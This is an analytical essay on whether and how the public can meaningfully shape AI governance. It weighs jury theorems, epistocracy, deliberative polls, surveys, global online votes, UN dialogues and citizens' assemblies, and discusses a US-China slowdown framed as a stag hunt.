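Public input has real influence when the company doesn't set the question, must respond to the answer, and loses something by ignoring the answer. The consultations so far have at best partly met the first two conditions and have not met the third.

Anthropic came closest in July 2026, when *Inviting hard questions* asked the public to send in its hardest questions about AI and gave "Who decides the rules for AI?" as an example. The company promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it was taking, and to be clear about where it fell short. The campaign's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, links to an account of progress so far. The campaign lets people raise subjects the company might have avoided, but Anthropic still chooses which questions to address and can withdraw the promise at any time.

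A firmer duty could require an AI company to answer any question with enough support within 60 days, and to say whether it would act and why. The British government similarly responds to any petition on Parliament's website that gets 10,000 signatures. Even if the company's answer was disappointing, critics could hold the company to it later.

It is harder to make a company face consequences for ignoring people, because someone with power over the company has to impose them. The campaigners who defended the OpenAI non-profit's control could turn to two attorneys general, and Cambridge's review board had the city council's backing.

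Rejecting public advice could have consequences for a company without giving the public a veto. For example, a regulator could convene a public panel on the standards for releasing frontier models, and require any company that rejected the panel's advice to publish its reasons and wait 30 days before a launch. OpenAI could still have refused to write tailored political messages, because it had a good reason and would have been willing to wait. A company with a weak reason would be more likely to follow the advice. A delay would also deter rich companies better than a fixed fine, since the companies with the most to gain from a launch would usually lose the most by waiting.

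If these burdens fell only on companies that chose to consult the public, the easiest way to avoid them would be to stop consulting it. Legislators would therefore have to impose the same duty on every frontier developer.

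## Whether ordinary people know enough to decide

A public panel on the standards for releasing frontier models would consist mostly of people who have never seen one tested. In October 2023, Meta asked people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 34% of the American participants knew beforehand what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (state something false as if it were true). Some philosophers think people who know so little about a subject shouldn't make decisions about it. Others reply that a large group can be right even when its members are unreliable, or that the most important questions about AI don't depend on expertise.

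### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. If a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing the right one, a majority of three voters is right about 57% of the time. With 101 voters the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 more than 99.9%. On average 55 or 56 of the 101 voters are right and a majority needs only 51, so the majority is wrong only when the number of voters who are right falls several below the average.

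The same arithmetic works against voters who are slightly worse than a coin toss. If each has a 45% chance of being right, a majority vote among 101 of them is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. Voters could easily be this unreliable on a technical question with a tempting wrong answer.

Adding voters improves a majority's accuracy much less when the voters share the same errors. If all 101 copy their answer from one newspaper that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time. Suppose instead that a misleading story circulates about one question in five, and each voter is right 35% of the time on those questions and 60% on the rest, which still averages 55%. The majority of 101 is then right about 78% of the time, and adding voters cannot raise that above 80%, because a large crowd gets every misleading question wrong. Most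 people learn about AI from a few news outlets and companies, so their mistakes are probably far from independent.

Specialists can share errors too, especially if they trained together or work for the same few developers. But the theorem doesn't favour lay people over them. Five independent specialists who are each right 75% of the time will have a correct majority about 90% of the time, which is more often than the 101 voters but less often than the 1,001. The theorem doesn't measure how often a crowd's members are right or how independently they think, and whether to trust the crowd depends on both.

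### Landemore's argument from diversity

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, bases her case for including ordinary people more on their differences than on their number. She argues that nobody can predict which problems a society will face, so nobody knows in advance whose knowledge it will need. In her view, including everyone, or a random sample, brings in the widest range of ways of seeing a problem, and this range matters more to a group's judgement than its members' individual ability. She would replace elected representatives with people chosen by lot.

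She supports the claim about ability mainly with Hong and Page's 2004 theorem, which Cremer and Kemp also cite. In Hong and Page's model, people take turns improving a plan until nobody in the group can improve it further. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four plans and three problem-solvers, here called Ana, Ben and Cara. The table shows what each of them does with each plan.

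| Starting plan | Value | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | Changes it to B | Leaves it | Changes it to B |
| B | 50 | Leaves it | Changes it to C | Leaves it |
| C | 75 | Changes it to D | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| D | 100 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Ana is the best of the three, with an average final value of 75 over the four starting plans, while Ben and Cara each average about 69. But if Ana starts with plan A, she gets stuck at B. When the group works together, Ana changes A to B, Ben changes B to C, and Ana changes C to D, the best plan. A team of five Anas would still get stuck at B. Landemore concludes that, under the right conditions, a random group of people who think differently is better than "a bunch of Einsteins".

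Romaniega objects that the theorem assumes almost everything it seems to prove. It assumes that even the best problem-solver sometimes gets stuck, and that for every imperfect plan, someone in the pool can improve it. A group that contains all the necessary people must then outperform the best individual. The theorem's team of "experts" consists of identical copies of one person, so it is no better than that person alone. Hong and Page describe the result as a reason to hire 20 random applicants from a pool of 1,000 instead of the 20 who scored just below the top applicant. But real high scorers aren't copies of each other, and the theorem's random group is so large that it will probably include the best problem-solver too. The group also always reaches unanimous agreement, which is rare in politics.

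Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which members can disagree and block each other, and the more capable group does better. He doesn't think this theorem describes real groups either, but he thinks it shows that the result depends on the assumptions chosen. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had criticized the original theorem in 2014, and its defenders' reply dealt mainly with its computer simulations.

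The criticism seems right about the theorem, but as Romaniega accepts, it doesn't make diversity useless. In his example, Ben and Cara together average about 81, better than Ana alone, but without her they can never turn plan C into D. That favours a mixed group, in which people with varied experience can question specialists. Landemore's point about uncertainty applies to some AI decisions more than others. We can easily predict what expertise a test for dangerous biological knowledge will need, but it is much harder to predict who will first notice how a chatbot is affecting schools or courts.

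### Brennan's case for rule by the informed

The American philosopher Jason Brennan draws the opposite conclusion in his book *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to a jury. If the jurors ignored the evidence or convicted a defendant because they disliked him, the defendant would have a right to a new trial. Brennan argues that citizens likewise have a right not to be subject to serious decisions made by an incompetent body, or made carelessly by a competent one. Most voters know little about politics, so he would consider experimenting with "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable.

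This could mean requiring voters to pass an exam, or giving extra votes to those who do. Brennan also discusses a subtler method, in which everyone votes, takes a quiz on basic facts and gives details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the government follows the estimate.

One objection to an exam is that richer and better-educated people tend to do better on such quizzes, so it would give more power to people who already have plenty. The statistical method reduces this problem because it can adjust for income and background, but it doesn't settle who writes the quiz. A quiz on AI could cover how developers train a model or how a benefits office uses one, and different people would pass depending on which it covered.

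Even if Brennan is right about voters, his principle doesn't support leaving decisions to AI companies. A court would also dismiss a juror who stood to gain from the verdict, however well she understood the evidence. Many of the people who know the most about frontier models own shares in the companies that make them.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Condorcet, Hong and Page all assume that a question has a right answer and that a group can do better or worse at finding it. Many decisions about AI involve both a question of that kind and a question about what matters.

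Suppose specialists agree that releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 50,000 people, and that it will speed up a new drug enough to save 200. The release would cause 50 deaths on average and prevent 200. One person supports it because it saves more lives. Another opposes it because she thinks it is wrong for a company to risk bystanders' lives to help other people. A third opposes it only because he believes the chance of an attack is 1 in 10.

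The third person has made a factual mistake, which the specialists can correct, and he may then change his mind. The first two agree on all the facts, and nothing in biology or computer science shows which of them is right. The reason for settling their disagreement by a vote is that their views count equally, and a vote can be fair even if it isn't a reliable way to find the truth.

In practice the two kinds of question are harder to separate. Specialists choose which harms to test for, and when they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, a lay panel would have to decide what to do. Still, a panel could set the highest acceptable risk and leave the measurements to specialists, though its members would need to understand what the measurements mean.

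### What people learn in a weekend

Meta's forum used deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the forum with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. YouGov first surveyed about 16,300 people and assigned those who were interested either to the forum or to a control group, which only answered the surveys.

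| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 |
| Control group | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 |
| Average share of correct answers on five knowledge questions, before and after | 30%, 34% | 36%, 48% | 35%, 45% | 41%, 50% |
| Participants who thought AI had a positive impact, before and after | 78%, 82% | 56%, 61% | 66%, 75% | 50%, 54% |
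| Proposals, out of 36, on which opinion changed significantly compared with the control group | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 |

People learned something, but not much. The briefing materials contained all the answers to the knowledge questions, yet the average participant still got about half or more of them wrong after the weekend. The largest gains were on the meaning of "hallucination", which 60% of the Germans knew afterwards, up from 40%. Gains tended to come with fewer "don't know" answers, so Chang and colleagues think people were mostly learning new facts rather than correcting false beliefs. They give no knowledge scores for the control group, so part of the improvement may come from taking the same quiz twice.

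Opinions changed modestly. The biggest change was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, compared with the control group. Support also fell in Spain and the United States. Participants also drew sensible distinctions. Majorities in all four countries opposed letting people use a chatbot to help with a relationship if the other person didn't know, but accepted it if the other person did.

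Some of the changes may be due to chance. With 36 proposals and the usual 5% threshold, about two in each country would look significant even if the forum had no effect, so the four American changes are weak evidence. The German participants differed from their control group on 13 proposals before the event, and five of the eight German changes narrowed those gaps, which could happen without any deliberation. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group finished, so the groups may also have differed in how interested they were.

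Meta chose the countries and the subject, and people left its forum with a better opinion of AI. An outside committee checked the briefing materials, which makes deliberate bias less likely. Still, a regulator would be a better host for a debate about whether Meta should release a model.

Later exercises have covered more than how chatbots should behave. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked people about Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from the whole country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Deliberation on a specific law is closer to what a legislature needs, although a sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if it is perfectly random.

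A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, in a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask for approval before completing an action. Participants could make this judgement about acceptable risk without knowing how agents work. But the forum's guiding questions, listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, were about how people should use agents and where users see most value in them, not whether companies should build more powerful ones.

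A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to hear evidence and make recommendations, can give people more time and more control over the answers. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents met over three weekends to discuss how their local government should use AI. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI* by New America, a think tank that took part in the project. The assembly shows that residents can agree on detailed advice, but without a control group or an outside assessment, there is little evidence of how good the advice was.

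### What the polls find

The AP-NORC polling centre surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

They have little confidence in politicians to deal with it. In the same survey, 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI. 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Independent experts did much better than the federal government or AI companies in Anthropic's 2025 survey. Many people who want AI to slow down may therefore be happy for specialists to manage it, provided the specialists don't work for the developers.

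People also say they want a role in these decisions. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a Democrat whom the AI industry had campaigned against when he ran for Congress. Few people would choose billionaires over the public, and an alternative such as "independent safety experts" might have been much more popular. AI also came last of the 13 issues voters said they cared about, so a politician could probably ignore their views on it without losing many votes.

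Question wording and answer options affect all these figures. Half the voters in Bores's poll said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC survey the same month, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Far fewer people chose slowing AI down in Anthropic's survey, where they could pick only three measures and many preferred others, such as legal liability.

Questions about a pause vary in the same way. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These findings can both be true because a pause can be temporary, but a campaigner could quote just one of them.

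Offering a middle option also makes a large difference. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Without it, many of the 37% would have had to pick a side. But all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so wording changes the size of the majority more than its direction.

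Pollsters can guard against loaded questions by writing them with an opponent. In September 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, worked on a poll of 1,018 likely voters with an economist who opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports that a large majority of those with an opinion still favoured the bill. The governor vetoed it later that month.

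Even a perfectly worded poll records what people think at the moment they are asked. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe ordinary polls as collecting "readily-available opinions" that people haven't had to justify to anyone. Fishkin designed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the question. Brennan's statistical method has the same aim, but it estimates informed opinions with a formula instead of informing people and asking them.

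Revel and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll depends on options its participants didn't write, and that its result is hypothetical. The voters who must live with a decision haven't spent a weekend studying it, and they may reject what the participants accepted. A government should therefore run an ordinary poll to find out whether a law will be popular, but it will learn more from a deliberative one if it wants advice on what the law should say.

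No one in these deliberations was asked whether AI companies should slow down, so it is unclear how many of the 64% would still say AI is moving too fast after hearing the arguments. People left Meta's forum more favourable to AI, but the small British group became more hostile to GM food after studying it in 2003.

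## Whether any body can speak for the whole world

Meta's forum on chatbots drew people from four countries, and most citizens' assemblies draw from only one. An American panel can't accept a risk on behalf of people in Peru, however well it deliberates. Organizers have tried three ways of giving people worldwide a say: letting users vote, bringing governments together, and choosing people by lot.

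### Votes of internet users

In 2000 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, let users around the world elect five of its 19 directors, one from each region. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email and a postal address could register. ICANN then posted each person a code, which made it harder to vote twice. About 158,000 people registered, 76,000 used their code to activate their membership, and 34,035 voted.

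| Region | Votes cast | Share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia and the Pacific | 17,745 | 52% |
| Europe | 11,309 | 33% |
| North America | 3,449 | 10% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,402 | 4% |
| Africa | 130 | 0.4% |

Africa had about 13% of the world's people but few internet connections, and its director won with 67 of 130 votes. Turnout also depended on recruitment, since campaigns in Japan and Germany signed up many voters. Reserving a seat for each region kept Asia and Europe from winning all five, but the Africans who voted were still too few to represent the continent.

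The directors had real power. Karl Auerbach, a critic of the organization who won the North American seat, sued when management restricted his access to ICANN's records, and he won in 2002. That year the board abandoned the elections. ICANN's leaders doubted that they could verify a worldwide electorate or stop an organized group from capturing it. A study committee had suggested letting only domain name owners vote, which would have made voters easier to check but excluded most internet users. The board instead had a committee nominate many of the directors.

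After users protested against new terms of service in February 2009, Facebook promised to put major changes to a vote, but the result would bind the company only if at least 30% of active users took part.

| Vote | Voters | Share of users | Voters needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009, on revised terms | About 666,000 | 0.3% | 60 million | 74% in favour, and Facebook adopted them |
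| June 2012, on a new data policy | About 343,000 | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% against, but Facebook adopted it |
| December 2012, on ending the votes | About 669,000 | 0.07% | 300 million | 88% against, but Facebook ended them |

None of the three votes would have been binding even with a turnout threshold of 1%. Facebook said its system, in which 7,000 comments triggered a vote, had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. The company had a fair point that a few hundred thousand volunteers couldn't speak for a billion users. But the threshold it chose let it treat everyone who didn't vote as supporting whatever it wanted to do.

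AI companies can now reach far more people than ICANN could. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes that they use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into a draft "global constitution", broken down by region so that averages didn't hide disagreements. People would then debate the draft with each other online. Later, if time allowed, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a final assembly that could amend or replace the draft.

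Landemore's proposed consultation is not a vote, so it needs no turnout threshold, but like ICANN, it would reach only people who are online. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, about 11% of the world's population. None of the three services whose reach Landemore cites (ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI) is officially available in mainland China. Chinese companies would have to run their own part of the consultation, as Landemore asks them to, and someone would then have to combine results from rival firms in rival countries.

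The models that summarize the answers may also distort them. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' responses often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Using several models to check each other might expose some errors, but the models could share the same bias, and a few companies would control them all.

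Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them without starting again. This is a reasonable defence of a draft that people can revise, but it would be a poor one for releasing a dangerous model, because there might be no chance to correct that decision.

### Governments in Geneva

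International meetings on AI have usually involved far fewer countries than the internet votes did. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's members, had joined none. Most of those 118 were in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

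The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to every country. Before the event, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* promised that "every country has a seat at the table of AI". EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, along with companies, campaigners and academics. Most of the 118 countries in the 2024 figure therefore had somewhere to speak, but the attendance count doesn't update that figure, because attending a meeting is easier than joining an agreement.

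The General Assembly set up the Dialogue by consensus so that governments and others could exchange experience and discuss cooperation. It covers only civilian AI and can't bind anyone. Its main product was an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. By contrast, climate treaty conferences can at least adopt commitments that states later ratify.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a global mechanism to ensure that AI benefits everyone, with priority for children's safety. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was too consequential for a few to shape. Forty independent experts presented an assessment of AI's opportunities and risks that they had completed in three months.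 Chima spoke for a campaign group, the Association for Progressive Communications, during the part of the meeting meant for high-level government speakers (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

The governments agreed on much less than the speeches might suggest. EJIL: Talk! compared their written statements and found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while statements from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights. The governments also wrote little about where they could deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. The recurring subject was access to the technology.

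That subject may matter more to a country with few computers than the pace of development in California. But the most inclusive meeting yet on AI made little progress on the decision that endangers the most people. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (de Mooij, 2026) argues that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The co-chairs found wide support for protecting children from AI. Their successors will be expected to work towards common understandings at a second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the scientific panel's work to plan it.

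The Dialogue also gives every state one seat, whether it has nearly 1.5 billion people, like India, or about 10,000, like Tuvalu. Many of the governments present don't hold free elections, so their delegates can't claim to have their citizens' consent. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has resisted the process. In February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes in the General Assembly against appointing the 40 experts.

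### A hundred people chosen by lot

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to represent people directly. Its organizers, a group of researchers and campaigners, wanted ordinary people to advise COP26, that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. A computer randomly picked 100 points on a map of the world, with crowded areas more likely to be chosen. Organizations near each point recruited several candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 members who together roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and attitudes to climate change.

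The members met online for nearly 70 hours between October and December. Local hosts supplied internet connections and often interpreted, so members didn't need to read, own a computer or speak English. This let someone without internet access take part on the same terms as a software engineer, which ICANN never managed to do.

The members agreed on a declaration that, among other things, called for serious environmental destruction to become a crime. The organizers presented an early version in Glasgow, but the negotiators there had not asked for advice and didn't have to respond to it. The early version had little visible effect on what the negotiators agreed. The assembly showed that such a group can be brought together and reach conclusions, but not that governments will follow them.

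A hundred people also can't represent every country. A country with 8 million people, about a thousandth of the world's population, would have about a one in ten chance of having someone among them. Nearly half of the UN's member states have fewer people than that. With 1,000 members, the chance would rise to 63%. Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, says that large random samples tend to reach the same conclusions whatever their exact size. But Tang concedes that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave most of humanity uninvited, and wants other meetings where anyone can contribute.

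Several people have proposed using sortition to govern AI worldwide. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. Another proposal, described by Democracy Without Borders, would add a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or have it replace the appointed directors. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) put forward a global assembly as one of five models for debate. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoped that a permanent assembly then being set up, initially to discuss climate change, could also bring the public into the AI debate.

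The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organizations, aims to connect assemblies to the official meetings. In a white paper published on the day the Geneva Dialogue opened, it asks organizers of such meetings to create "docking points", which are set places in their procedures for hearing and answering the public's conclusions. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) explains that these conclusions would come from both a global process and local community assemblies. In September the campaign was holding workshops to write a toolkit for the local assemblies.

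The citizens' track on AI governance has some official help. Switzerland's foreign ministry co-hosted a planning workshop, described in Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), which also looked at a similar track for climate policy launched in 2025. *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) lists 12 co-organizers of another workshop, held at the UN's Geneva headquarters, on linking citizens to the Dialogue and to Geneva's 2027 AI summit.

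A docking point would fix part of what went wrong in Glasgow, because officials would have agreed beforehand to listen. But a duty to listen and answer still counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation. The white paper that Davies summarizes in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* also says that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". The 2021 assembly doesn't support that claim, because the climate talks stayed about as deadlocked as before.

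### The stag hunt

In September 2026, days after Amodei's first call to slow down, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a more ambitious role for a world assembly. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments, and would help the United States and China trust each other enough to slow down together.

They describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials resist binding American rules by saying China would win if the United States slowed down. An international agreement would take away that excuse and make it easier to restrain American companies. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown.

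People often describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think this one is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and leaves only if he fears that someone else will.

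In each cell of this table, the first number is the result's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their order determines what kind of game it is.

| | China slows down | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both slow down, neither gains by racing, because 4 is better than 3. If both race, neither gains by slowing down alone, because 2 is better than 0. So either outcome can last, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

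Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability *p* that China will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If American officials think the chance is 50%, they will race, although they would prefer a joint slowdown. If inspections and other evidence raise their estimate to 80%, they will slow down without anyone having to punish them or change what they want.

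*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. But the argument holds only if leading alone is worth less to a country than slowing down together. If leading alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance would then achieve nothing, because each country would do better by racing even if it were certain its rival would slow down.

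Which game the countries are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a lone lead is worth 6 if nothing goes wrong and −10 if it ends in catastrophe, and the other numbers stay the same. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the lead is worth 5.2 on average, so racing is always the better choice. Above 12.5%, the lead is worth less than 4 and the game is a stag hunt again. A president who thinks the danger is negligible and one who takes Amodei's estimates seriously would therefore be playing different games, even if they agreed on everything else.

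President Trump's public statements fit the first description better. In September he rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A citizens' assembly can offer him assurance about China, but he would first have to be persuaded that winning is dangerous. The panel of scientists is better placed to persuade him, if he will listen.

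### What an assembly would add to inspections

Landemore and Tang argue that the two countries need both verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which could supply the verification. But the companies choose these evaluators and define the risk levels they judge against, so a Chinese official has little reason to trust the evaluators' reports.

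That is a convincing criticism of the present evaluators. An independent assembly could address part of it by setting the limits itself, since lay people can judge how much risk to accept. But it couldn't inspect a data centre, so each government would still rely on technical inspectors and on its own ability to check their work.

Rival states have agreed to limit weapons without a world assembly. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and because they distrusted each other deeply, each side's inspectors visited the other's bases. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar case for an AI pact based on agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose an agreement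 led by the United States and China to limit the scale of training and dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other.

Fast detection also makes cheating less tempting. If inspectors find a secret training run within two weeks, the cheater gains at most a two-week lead before its rival resumes work. Inspecting AI is harder than counting missiles, because the same computers can run hospital software or train a frontier model, and algorithms are easy to hide. But an assembly wouldn't make inspection easier.

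The better case for the assembly is that a deal between two governments would settle the matter for everyone else. Washington and Beijing might agree on a pace that suited their own companies and left other countries exposed to the risk. Assembly members from Nigeria or Indonesia could object publicly, and neither government would otherwise have much reason to let them. On this view, the assembly is meant more to give people a say than to create trust.

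### Who would run it

Any convener would have to be acceptable to both sides. Landemore has called the UN the natural choice for the concluding assembly in her earlier plan. It could give an assembly official standing and money, and no other organization has nearly every country as a member. But the UN answers to governments, and the assembly is meant to be independent of them. Washington's opposition to the scientific panel suggests that it might reject an assembly simply because the UN convened it.

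A private organizer would be freer but easier to dismiss. Western foundations, universities and campaign groups support much of the work on citizens' assemblies. Chinese officials could reasonably ask who paid and who chose the speakers, and American officials would ask the same about an assembly in Shanghai. The assembly is meant to build trust between the two countries, but its findings won't matter unless both already have some trust in it.

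Organizers could reduce the problem by sharing control. Institutions from countries with opposed interests could each nominate speakers, approve the briefing materials and have the right to publish objections. They could draw the lots in public, using a random number that nobody could predict or alter. These steps would make it harder for one side to rig the assembly, though either side could still refuse to take part.

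### Members who can't speak freely

Sortition needs a way to contact people at random. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of them made with AI. Tang says it then chose a group of 447 people that matched the population and seated them at tables of ten. An AI facilitated the discussions, and people had to persuade the other nine at their table before an idea could go further.

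That worked in a free society whose government wanted the answers. Roughly two in five people live in countries that Freedom House, an American monitoring group, rates as "not free". About 17 of every 100 members of a world assembly would come from China, compared with four from the United States. The Chinese authorities could forbid recruitment, choose the candidates themselves, or leave members unsure what would happen to them if they criticized official policy. A member who supported slowing down might only be repeating what she thought was safe to say.

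Secret ballots and pseudonyms would protect members to some extent. For very sensitive questions, survey researchers have a method that uses a coin toss. Each member tosses a coin in private, says "slow down" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a member who says "slow down" means it or just got heads, but the organizers can estimate the group's opinion. If 60% really want to slow down, about 80% will say so. Members who give the other answer do reveal what they think, so the organizers must assign heads to whichever answer is riskier to give. The method also needs a large group, because the margin of error would be nearly 40 percentage points with 17 people and about five with 1,000.

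None of this protects people while they talk, and members of an assembly, unlike survey respondents, argue with each other. A government that controls the phone network may be able to identify a speaker who uses a pseudonym. Organizers could recruit Chinese people living abroad instead, but emigrants differ from those who stayed, and some have relatives at home whom the authorities could threaten.

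Leaving out closed societies would be worse for this purpose, because the assembly would lose about two-fifths of humanity and one of the two countries it was meant to reassure. It seems better to include members from those societies, publish the results with and without them, and not ask anyone to speak under their own name. If the two sets of results agreed, it would matter less whether some members had been afraid.

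### Briefings and translation

Members who know little about AI depend heavily on what the organizers tell them. A briefing that gives Aaronson's 2% as an acceptable risk of extinction would probably lead to a different discussion from one that begins with a patient waiting for a cure. People can also disagree about what counts as balanced, because a booklet that gives each side one page can make a fringe opinion look as common as the majority's.

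Translators also have to make choices. English distinguishes AI safety, which includes preventing accidents and loss of control, from AI security, which is protection against attackers. Chinese normally uses *anquan* for both, and Spanish uses *seguridad*. If an assembly voted for "stronger AI safety before faster progress", some members might have voted against reckless development and others against hackers, and the published result would then show an agreement that didn't exist.

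In 2021 some members followed the discussion through a local host, who had considerable influence over what they heard and what others heard from them. AI translation would now be cheaper and reduce dependence on one person, but the companies whose pace is under discussion make many of the best systems. Landemore's warning about the values of AI summarizers applies to AI translators too. Before members vote, organizers should have a second translator put the text back into English, which can catch the *anquan* problem.

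Assembly organizers could also test how much their briefing materials matter. They could draw three assemblies from the same population and give one a briefing written by supporters of faster AI, another a briefing by supporters of a pause, and the third a briefing by a neutral committee. If all three accepted roughly the same level of risk, the briefing would matter less than critics feared. If they didn't, it would be wrong to describe any one result as the will of humanity. Running three assemblies would triple the cost, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

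### Why Washington or Beijing would listen

Public opinion at home hasn't yet moved the American government. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A president who rejects that view from his own voters has little reason to accept it from a few hundred strangers, most of whom can't vote in American elections. China's leaders don't face competitive elections. They speak favorably of governing AI through the UN, but they see the UN as a forum for governments.

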